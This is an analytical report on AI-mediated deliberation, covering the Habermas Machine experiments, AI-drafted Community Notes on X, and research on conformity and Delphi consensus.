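Both systems use Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. In the Habermas Machine, a version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) writes the drafts. The researchers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. A smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, reads the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and gives the draft a score, r. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the model

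P(the member prefers draft A to draft B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the member prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

In the experiments, each simulated election used the Schulze method to choose between 16 drafts, and the machine ran several elections so that people had more than one statement to compare. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated elections mattered most for how strongly people agreed with the result. The machine therefore searches for whatever text the group will rank highest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe that this aim may conflict with deliberation itself.

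### What participants did

A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members. Before starting, everyone rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. The group then took each question in turn:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The machine wrote drafts from these opinions and returned the winners of its simulated elections.
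3. Members rated how much they agreed with each statement and how good its argument was, then ranked the statements. A real election, also by the Schulze method, chose the winner.
4. Each member criticised the winning statement in private.
5. The machine wrote revised statements, and members rated and ranked these too.
6. Members chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and answered a few questions about their own views.

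After the third question, everyone rated the original positions again.

Participants never talked to one another. The procedure imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side separately before proposing something they might all accept. This keeps a forceful speaker from dominating, but it also gives participants no chance to get to know each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Agreement on a text is weak evidence that those relationships have grown stronger.

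### The comparison with human mediators

For this test, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their pay for writing statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

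Neither the mediators nor the machine received criticisms, so the result compares only first drafts. The mediators were ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better. The machine used Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and current language models write far better. However, a larger model is not necessarily a better mediator. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their specially trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that was given only written instructions.

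Length might explain part of the machine's lead, because its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', and participants tended to favour longer texts. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found stronger agreement with the machine's statements. In the article, they report this result for the agreement ratings but not for the rankings behind the 56% figure, so the ratings are the safer evidence.

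Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. They also thought the mediators' statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

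Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, but none of the experiments tested whether this knowledge changed their ratings. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, the MINT research group's summary of a reply to the study, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices behind its design. Researchers could test for this effect by giving two groups the same statement and telling only one of them that AI wrote it.

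### The effect of criticism

The researchers ran the full procedure with 1,692 people in 349 groups, divided into three cohorts. In each cohort, most people preferred the revised statement to the first one.

| Cohort | Preferred the revised statement | Rise in agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | 64% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 66% | 5.9 points |

The preference for the revised statement held after adjusting for length. But people had spent several minutes criticising the first statement before they saw the revised one. People often value a thing more because they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. If that explains the preference, any second draft would have done well.

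To test this, the researchers had 245 new participants in 50 groups write criticisms as usual, but the machine used the criticisms for only some of its new statements. Again adjusting for length, the researchers found that participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. Participants had done the same amount of work before seeing either kind of statement, so effort cannot explain the difference.

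This is among the best evidence in the study, because only the machine's access to the criticisms varied. It shows that revision made the text more acceptable, but not exactly why. For example, Dan may have raised his rating of the second camera draft partly because he was pleased that someone had listened to him.

### Movement within groups

The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the minority's share of members from the majority's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average.

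When a group of five goes from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split, its score rises by 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore what we would see if one member joined the majority in one group out of five and the other four groups did not change. Unanimity became more common, rising from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort. Unanimity here means only that all five members were on the same side of the question. They may still have differed greatly on how much it mattered or what to do next.

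Reading other people's opinions or answering the same question twice is unlikely to explain the rise in agreement. In another experiment, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not rise (the estimated change was −0.5 points), and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant.

But the control participants, besides receiving no mediation, also thought less about the question, because they wrote no criticisms and saw no revised texts. They had no discussion either. Reading a few paragraphs by strangers did not bring them together, but a conversation with those strangers might have.

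The rounds with human mediators help to show whether convergence depends on criticism, since those groups had no criticism phase. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the human's statement beat the machine's, the researchers found a similar convergence of views. Criticism therefore may not be necessary. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not be necessary either, suggesting that the cause may be caucus mediation itself.

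They also found that people who agreed more strongly with the final statement moved further towards the initial positions of the others in their group. They take this to mean that a good statement helps people shift their perspective. The shift could also come first, because someone who has already accepted the others' arguments will naturally like a statement that contains them.

### The pull of the majority

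Groups started with some disagreement in 803 of the 1,047 rounds. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of these rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. The gap between these figures understates the tendency to join the majority, because minorities would grow more often if people switched sides at random. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority.

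One explanation is that the machine favoured the majority in its drafts. To check, the researchers used software that turns a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a short yes answer and a short no answer, such as answers for and against raising taxes, and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. The group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions 96% of the time.

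This method also gave an estimate of how much weight the machine put on each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because minority members objected to the first draft and the machine revised it in response. Even so, more people moved towards the majority than away from it.

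The researchers then checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. They found no significant relationship, and concluded that the contents of the statements caused the movement, not exposure to the majority's view. That conclusion is too strong, because the software's measure accounted for only 41% of the variation in people's own position ratings, and an imprecise measure can hide a real relationship. Readers can also infer from a balanced statement which side most of the group is on, so the check does not rule out conformity.

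### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, where people sign up for paid studies. For a more representative test, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. They recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. It had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, both of which are usual in a citizens' assembly.

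People agreed with the group statements about as strongly as in the earlier cohorts, preferred the revised versions, and again moved closer together within their groups. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions they did:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
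| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The evidence of a shift in opinion is strong only for prisons and asylum. The other three shifts narrowly passed the usual 5% significance test, and with nine questions there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if opinion did not shift on any of them.

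Separate groups that move the same way may have found the same good arguments independently. But the same model drafted statements for all of them, so a slant in the model could also have pushed them in one direction. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, and the exception was national pride.

Tessler and colleagues tested for bias by checking whether groups moved further towards a proposal when the machine's statements leaned towards it. The relationship was positive but not significant, and they conclude that bias in the model does not explain the shifts. The test has the same weakness as the one for majority-leaning drafts. It also measures only which side a statement favours, not which arguments it includes or how well it presents them, so a statement in the middle of a group's opinions could still make a better case for one side.

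The assembly also had no comparison group that spent the three weeks without the machine. The natural choice would have been an assembly with human mediators and the same nine questions. If its members had moved the same way on prisons and asylum, the model's bias would be a much less plausible explanation for the shift.

### How participants described their own views

After each question, participants reported whether their view had changed. They said it had not in 60.3% of cases, that it had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%, and that it had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Yet when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

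If everyone answered both questions, then in at least 27% of cases a person reported no change and picked the group's text over their own. These answers can be consistent, because someone who opposed compulsory voting at the start may still oppose it and think the group statement explains why better than the paragraph they wrote in five minutes. The group statement is usually longer, and it draws on the other members' opinions as well as theirs. In almost a quarter of the rounds, all the members started on the same side, so a good summary could have represented most of them without changing anyone's mind.

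The result also has less favourable explanations. Participants had just helped to choose the statement, and some may have felt they ought to stand by it. The two answers account for nearly every case, so the survey had no option for people who thought that neither text, or both, expressed their view. Tessler and colleagues add that some people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it does not fully match their own view. They call this a form of "settled disagreement".

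The 66.6% therefore measures how well the text represented people, not how many of them it persuaded. The 30.1% comes closer to measuring persuasion, but it relies on people noticing and reporting changes in their opinions. In the choice-blindness experiments described earlier, many people defended answers they had never given, so people's reports of what they thought an hour ago may also be unreliable.

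### What one revision shows about convergence

Roughly two thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one, so the text had improved, but further revision may have kept changing which draft the group preferred. A third draft might beat the second just as easily and, because majority preferences can be cyclic, then lose to the first. To test this, researchers would have to run more rounds until new drafts stopped winning, then put the last draft to a vote against the earlier ones. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues noted that the process could continue for more rounds, but the experiments stopped after one.

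The machine's treatment of minorities raises the same difficulty. Their weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 after one set of criticisms. If the majority had then objected to the revised text, the next draft might have lowered it again. Tessler and colleagues argue that the machine was finding real common ground, not oscillating, because people preferred the revision. That preference shows that the first change was popular, but two drafts are too few to rule out oscillation.

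Participants rated their positions before the first question and after the last one, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much of the movement came from the first statement and how much from the revision. They also gave the second set of ratings immediately after the session, and there was no follow-up survey a week or a month later. The members of the citizens' assembly did come back the following week, but to discuss three new questions. Some of them may have returned to their old views by then.

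### Successors up to 2026

The three cohorts and the assembly replicated the main results, but the same team ran all of them with the same machine. Later studies have mostly used different procedures or reanalysed the original data.

Dong and colleagues, who include Bakker, tested whether the machine's statements won agreement by being vague. They reanalyzed about 70 statements on each of eight topics, all from groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. The vaguer statements did not meet with clearly less disagreement, so vagueness is an unlikely explanation for the machine's success, though the measure of vagueness relied on simulated readers.

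Another Google DeepMind team put the AI into a live conversation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide money between charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. Each person proposed a division alone, discussed it with the others in a five-minute text chat, and then proposed one again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

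In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group tried three conditions in random order. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the discussion as it went along. In another, the model intervened when it detected problems such as people drifting off topic or agreeing too early. The third had no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although the researchers had planned the study to be large enough to detect a small effect.

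Participants still preferred a facilitator, most often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, although overall agreement did not change. People's satisfaction with AI mediation is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the discussion.

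This does not refute the Habermas Machine results, because these facilitators wrote no group statement for people to accept or revise. Dividing money between charities may also leave less room for creative wording than a question about compulsory voting. However, the study includes the comparison the earlier experiments lacked, a group of people who just talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues showed that mediation did better than silent reading, but it is still unknown whether it would do better than a conversation of the same length.

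Habermolt, the website where AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf, has no fixed number of rounds, so it could support the long-running loop that the 2024 experiments did not attempt. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, with 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. But Low and colleagues found that 82% of opinions never changed, and that no agent had more than one recorded ranking for any discussion.

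A stable result on Habermolt may therefore mean only that nobody has come back to check it. When users do edit an opinion, the site does not record whether their agent had misrepresented them or they had changed their minds. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was.

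## AI-drafted fact-checking notes on X

Community Notes offers far more data on repeated revision than the Habermas Machine or Habermolt, because tens of thousands of volunteers judge drafts that may appear under real posts. Its task is also narrower than agreeing on a camera policy, since a good source can often settle a question such as when someone filmed a video.

X lets AI draft notes in two ways. Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI writers, programs that submit notes on posts users have flagged as misleading. Contributors rate these notes as they do human ones, and the rating form labels them as AI-written. Since February 2026, X has also tested Collaborative Notes, which its language model, Grok, drafts and then revises after contributors have rated them and suggested changes.

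*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that X checks 50 trial notes from each new AI writer before the writer can publish. The notes are checked for working links, abusive language, and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that reach helpful status minus the number contributors reject, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Contributors' ratings therefore affect both how many notes each AI writer may write and which of them become public.

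### How a collaborative note changes

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe the revision cycle:

1. A contributor with a strong record of helpful notes requests a note on a post.
2. Grok reads the post, the replies, any images or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam or that a model considers inaccurate, and Grok can try again up to ten times.
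3. Contributors rate the draft as they would any other note, and may suggest changes in their own words.
4. Once the draft has at least five ratings, X's bridging formula scores it. The draft becomes public, receives a "not helpful" verdict, or waits for more ratings.
5. The system considers a new version. It checks whether the story has changed, which suggestions to use, and whether the new text differs enough from the old one. It replaces rejected notes readily, but public ones only for strong reasons, such as an inaccuracy.
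6. Contributors rate the new version from scratch. The note locks after two weeks without a change.

Unlike in the Habermas Machine experiments, software chooses between the old version and the new one. X says the system "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement" (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Contributors can stop a bad revision from becoming public, but they can't vote between it and the version it replaced.

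De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The notes had 19,146 versions across 10,600 posts and received 211,850 ratings and suggestions. About 40% of the suggestions disputed a factual claim, and another 21% concerned X's policies or whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits to wording or layout, but only 4% of objections to the use of AI and 1.2% of value judgements. These adoption rates may be slightly low, because the model that compared the versions was told to answer "no" when in doubt.

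Ignoring value judgements makes sense for a fact-check. One contributor's suggestion was "Why are you defending a pedophile?", which an editor can't use to improve the note. But ignoring them would be a serious fault in a drafter writing about the town's cameras, because Edith's objection to filming in public is a value judgement.

### Better scores from different raters

On average, both the last version of a collaborative note and its best-scoring version did better than the first. The best-scoring version's improvement is weak evidence, since the best of several versions can't score lower than the first. The comparison with the last version is more informative, but the system mostly replaces notes that have received poor ratings, and some of those notes probably scored poorly only because of who happened to rate them first. They would tend to score better with new raters even if Grok changed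 nothing. X could measure this effect by showing some of these notes to new raters unchanged.

Scores rarely improved steadily, often rising with one version and falling with the next, but notes with at least four versions gained more overall than notes with two or three. De and colleagues attribute the larger gains to sustained revision. However, interesting posts may attract both more versions and more ratings, and X's formula gives a well-liked note a higher score when more people have rated it.

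The researchers also examined 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion and had scores from before and after the change. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a factual claim gained about 0.085 points more than others, a large difference given that a note needs a score of 0.40 to become public. Criticisms of sources, which Grok was most likely to adopt, had no clear effect. Suggestions from frequent raters were associated with larger gains, and suggestions from people at the political extremes with smaller ones.

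A draft can gain support without anyone changing their mind, because many of the people who rate one version do not rate the next. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the first version's raters also rated the second. The share fell to 30.5% for the third version and 21.7% for the fifth. Suppose ten people rate a draft and four call it helpful. Four of the ten return to rate the second version, two favourably and two unfavourably, just as before. Six new people also rate it, and five of them call it helpful. Support has risen from 40% to 70%, though none of the returning raters changed their rating.

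X's formula corrects for differences in the two audiences' generosity and politics, but it cannot detect whether the people who left had a particular objection to this note. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters of new versions and using the ratings of those who rate several versions to estimate how everyone else would have responded. These repeated ratings would also show whether the people who objected to a draft accept the revision.

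Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status and became public, compared with 14.1% of notes from AI writers and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Counting each version as a separate note could explain only a small part of this gap, because posts had fewer than two versions on average and human notes reached helpful status five times as often. A more likely cause is a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while notes from AI writers had 12 and human notes had 23. Miller and colleagues report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become public, so more than half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance, whatever people thought of them.

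The people who rated collaborative notes were more politically polarised than the raters of other notes and had cast more ratings, an average of 936 each compared with 252. Still, collaborative notes reach posts that other writers miss. Nobody had proposed any other note on 76.5% of the posts that had a collaborative note.

### Why comparisons of AI and human notes differ

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI writers do better than people. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US free-market think tank R Street, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

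| Share of notes reaching helpful status | AI writers | People |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street, only notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| De and colleagues, all notes since Collaborative Notes began | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, posts with both kinds of note | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, the same posts, notes with at least 30 ratings | 23.9% | 27.0% |
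| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |

A note's chance of success depends heavily on which post it addresses. Human notes succeeded 8.9% of the time across X, but 18.0% of the time on the posts that Li and Bakker's program had chosen. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, so people are more likely to want a note on those posts. People can write about any post, and many of their notes warn of cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly don't cover. R Street also found that 17.6% of human notes described a post as not misleading, which the system does not let AI writers do. Much of R Street's two-to-one gap may therefore come from what the notes were about rather than how well they were written.

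Li and Bakker's comparison avoids that problem, but the AI notes in it tended to be written later than the human ones. An AI writer cannot see a post until enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. The later notes got fewer ratings, with a median of 29 compared with 51, and X's formula marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only notes with at least 30 ratings, or notes written within an hour of each other, the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

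They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. So when the post and the raters are the same, people seem to like this program's notes slightly more, but the notes are no more likely to become public.

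AI notes also appealed to raters across the political spectrum. On posts with both kinds of note, left-leaning raters called AI notes helpful 77% of the time and human notes 68%. The figures were 88% and 77% for raters in the centre, and 72% and 68% for those on the right. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes. Li and Bakker found that their program sometimes took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally.

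R Street's highest figures, 88.8% and 68.5%, leave out every note without a verdict, about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human ones. Some of these notes had very few ratings, but others had many and divided people along political lines. A note that one side likes and the other rejects therefore does not count against its writer. The measure is useful for comparing accepted notes with rejected ones, but it is a poor measure of how often a writer can get opponents to agree.

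R Street nevertheless uses it to predict what would happen if people rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, and estimates that 6,193 would reach helpful status. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that all of the notes would get a verdict and that they would succeed as often as notes that already have one. With more ratings, some would prove divisive and stay unpublished.

### Verdicts that a model predicts

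The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work there, report on their own program over four weeks in June 2026. Excluding collaborative notes, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. The company has an interest in these results, but it has published the program's code, and outsiders can download the notes and ratings.

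The Community Writer uses few ratings because models screen its notes before and after people see them:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three notes each. Another model picks the best note from each version.
3. Further models predict whether contributors will find the note helpful, compare it with 200 recent successes and failures, and check its sources against screenshots of the post.
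4. After the program submits a note, a deletion model checks for new ratings every minute and removes the note if it is unlikely to succeed.

The largest list of flagged posts that month contained 682,889 posts. The program drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 ended up with a helpful note from it. Contributors could therefore rate its notes on only about 12% of the posts it had drafted notes for. The Habermas Machine's simulated elections filter drafts in a similar way.

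The deletion model goes further because it acts while people are voting. A note usually needs five ratings before X can reject it and ten before X can publish it, but the deletion model can remove a note after three if its confidence is high. People gave those three ratings, but the outcome depends on a prediction of how later contributors would have rated the note. If the first people to see a note about a breaking story are unusually sceptical, the model may delete it before anyone else can rate it. A deleted note collects no more ratings, so nobody can check whether the prediction was right. SpaceXAI could estimate the error rate by leaving up a random sample of the notes the model would otherwise delete.

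Early deletion does save volunteers' time and limit the harm a false draft can do. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that falsely dated a new video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts that X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The acceptance rule had worked, but contributors could see the draft before there was a verdict.

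### Whether AI writers crowd people out

In November 2025, Mantzarlis (2025) still judged in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that AI writers were not replacing people. The following May, Indicator, the publication he writes for, reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of the month. It argued that X had handed a project meant to "broaden the range of voices" to bots and the few people who run them. DiResta (2026) adds in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that now dominate the system.

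Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, replied to Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes, citing their growing number on X. Contributors must rate a note favourably before it appears, so the growth is evidence that they find AI notes useful, but not that they would have preferred them to notes a person might have written.

Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. They conclude that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some surely did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up writing notes because a program usually proposes one first. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's was first 60% of the time.

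R Street found no sign that AI-written notes had displaced human-written ones up to March 2026. People wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout the period, while AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. But AI writers still produced only 12.7% of notes in March, and by June the Community Writer alone produced 41%.

According to later figures from Miller and colleagues, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and late September 2026. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them, all other writers together produced roughly 89 helpful notes for every 100 that people had produced a year earlier. By this rough estimate, human output of helpful notes would have fallen by at least 11%, even as readers saw many more notes.

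AI may not be the cause of such a fall, since Indicator had already reported in 2025 that contributors were leaving. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Publication seems to encourage people to stay. Among contributors whose first note scored close to the 0.40 threshold, those just above it were 5% more likely to write another. If AI notes take ratings that human notes would have received, they could speed up the decline by leaving more human notes unpublished.

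For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers. They regarded Community Notes and AI writers as tools that could support their work but not replace it.

### The shortage of raters

AI writers can produce almost unlimited numbers of notes, but only people can rate them. In June 2026, 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte found that 68.8% of older unpublished notes whose ratings were good but too few received no more ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

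Whether AI makes the shortage worse depends partly on how well it chooses posts. R Street calculates that contributors gave 304 ratings for every AI note that reached helpful status, compared with 908 for every human one. By that measure, AI notes make better use of volunteers' time, although the choice of posts also affects this comparison. But contributors marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months, which wasted about 6,900 hours if each rating took a minute and a half.

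One way to reduce raters' work is to combine notes instead of adding new ones. Supernotes, a 2025 proposal from a team that included De, uses a language model to merge the notes people have already proposed on a post into a single text, and a second model to predict how helpful contributors would find it. According to Laprevotte, the team proposed this because 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. The merged text draws on claims that people chose to make, which partly answers the worry that nobody vouches for an AI-drafted statement. The team tested Supernotes with recruited participants, not on X.

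R Street proposes showing raters notes from writers with good records first, and having several AI models, trained on the ratings of people with different politics, make a first assessment of notes. The models' ratings would be labeled and count for less than human ones. This could clear the backlog, but a note might then reach helpful status partly because one set of models had predicted what people would accept and another had rated the note favorably. X would still need contributors to rate some notes without seeing the models' ratings, to check independently whether the predictions were right.

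## Conformity and how to tell it from persuasion by reasons

Contributors on X who see an AI's verdict before they rate a note may agree because the note is right, or only because the AI has already approved it. People who see one another's votes are in a similar position. Suppose the council resends its second camera draft unchanged, along with the vote, in which four of the five residents accepted the draft, and a comment from Carmen. She writes that the next town put cameras in its market square five years ago and people still sit and talk there as they always did. Edith, who first rated the draft 2 because she thinks filming changes how people behave, now gives it a 5.

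Carmen's comment may have persuaded her, in which case she would have changed her mind even if Carmen had been the draft's only supporter. Or she may have reasoned that four sensible neighbours are unlikely to be wrong. This is informational conformity, which means treating a group's view as evidence that the view is right. Or she may dislike the cameras as much as before but not want to be the one person holding everybody up. This is normative conformity, which means moving towards the group's position to fit in.

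The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, so Edith's 5 could be a real endorsement in either of the first two cases. It is also often sensible to treat other people's views as evidence. But if she accepts the draft because four others do, her vote adds no independent judgement to theirs. The psychologist Solomon Asch wrote in 1955 that "consensus, to be productive, requires that each individual contribute independently" (quoted in a Macmillan textbook).

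### Sherif's light and Asch's lines

In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light and asked them how far it moved. The light seemed to drift because they had nothing to compare its position with. *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975) reproduces some of the results. People who first judged alone gave different distances, but once they could hear one another's answers, groups of two or three settled on a common figure within three sessions. Sherif could also shift the estimates by telling people that they were underestimating the movement. The conformity was probably informational, since other people's answers were the only evidence anyone had.

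Asch gave people a much easier task, judging the length of a line. *The power of social influence* describes how six confederates first gave a wrong answer aloud, and on average 35% of the real participants followed them. Asch concluded that the conformity was more normative than informational, according to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*. Conformity in such experiments has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s, but researchers still find considerable conformity wherever they look for it. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication by Ušto and colleagues with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Of these students, 59% conformed at least once, which is a different measure from Asch's average and not comparable with it. Students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

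In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that most researchers had lumped different kinds of influence together. They also pointed out that the participants in experiments such as Sherif's and Asch's were not acting as members of a group. Edith's neighbours are a group, and she will meet them again, so she may feel more pressure than a stranger in a laboratory would.

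Researchers have also tried Asch's method on political opinions. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an early experiment by Kenneth Hardy on attitudes to divorce, in which six confederates gave reasons as well as opinions. That made the situation more like a real debate, but made it harder to tell whether the reasons or the number of opponents influenced people.

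### The charge against Delphi

The Delphi method repeats anonymous judgements with feedback, much as a validation loop does, and critics have been asking for 50 years whether its consensus is real. Anonymity should weaken normative conformity, because nobody knows who is holding out. Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND himself, thought that its consensus was "specious" all the same. He made four main points:

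- Experts know that the organisers will report the median as the best estimate, so showing them the median amounts to telling them the correct answer.
- The procedure rewards conformity. Often only the experts far from the median have to justify themselves, and by the third or fourth round a holdout threatens everyone with the same questions again.
- Dalkey himself had reported that numbers alone produced as much consensus as numbers with reasons.
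- Delphi panels converge in three or four rounds, about as fast as the people in Sherif's dark room.

Sackman contrasted this with authentic consensus, which people reach by learning from one another and arguing the matter out.

Dalkey's result is the best of this evidence, because if reasons add nothing to convergence, they are unlikely to be its main cause. But an estimate can be informative without a reason attached, and an expert whose estimate is ten times everybody else's has good grounds to check it. The comparison with Sherif is weaker, because people who sensibly learn from one another's estimates can also converge within a few rounds. Sackman read about 150 Delphi studies and acknowledged that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

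A 2015 simulation shows how much measured agreement conformity can produce by itself. Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, gave simulated experts random first ratings from 1 to 10. In each later round, every expert moved towards the average of a nearby cluster of opinion:

next rating = c × cluster average + (1 − c) × own last rating

If c is 0, nobody changes their rating, and if c is 1, everyone adopts their cluster's average. Varying c between these limits changed the share of pairs of experts who agreed by 48 percentage points, although the experts had no knowledge to share. The range holding the middle half of the ratings, another common measure of consensus, changed by only about three quarters of a point and depended much more on the number of experts.

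Experts do not always move towards the majority. Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues (2021) ran five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health experts judged whether various categories were relevant. In the third round, the experts saw what percentage had called each category relevant in the second. Agreement rose further when that figure was 75% or more, but when it was lower, opinions tended to shift away from the group's, and agreement fell.

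Chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would tend to pull very high percentages back down. The experts may still have become more decisive by thinking for longer, and a group that rated the categories again without feedback would show how much of the shift that explains. If residents behave like these experts, publishing vote totals would exaggerate small differences between drafts. For example, if residents learned that 60% accept the first camera draft and 80% accept the second, support for the first would fall and support for the second would rise.

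Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from a review of social psychology that both kinds of pressure persist even when panellists are anonymous. Panellists may take an expert's confidence as a sign of status, whether or not the expert knows more, and a visible consensus can override a minority that is right. But Bolger and Wright also report that people usually give their own view too much weight and so change it too little when they receive advice. Removing every social influence would therefore also remove some useful corrections.

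In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) deliberately put 252 people in the minority. Participants answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and gave a reason each time. They then saw 6 to 18 answers that the researchers had collected earlier, two thirds of which always contradicted their own. After seeing these, they could revise their answer. Participants' initial confidence did not predict whether they changed their answer, but those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often.

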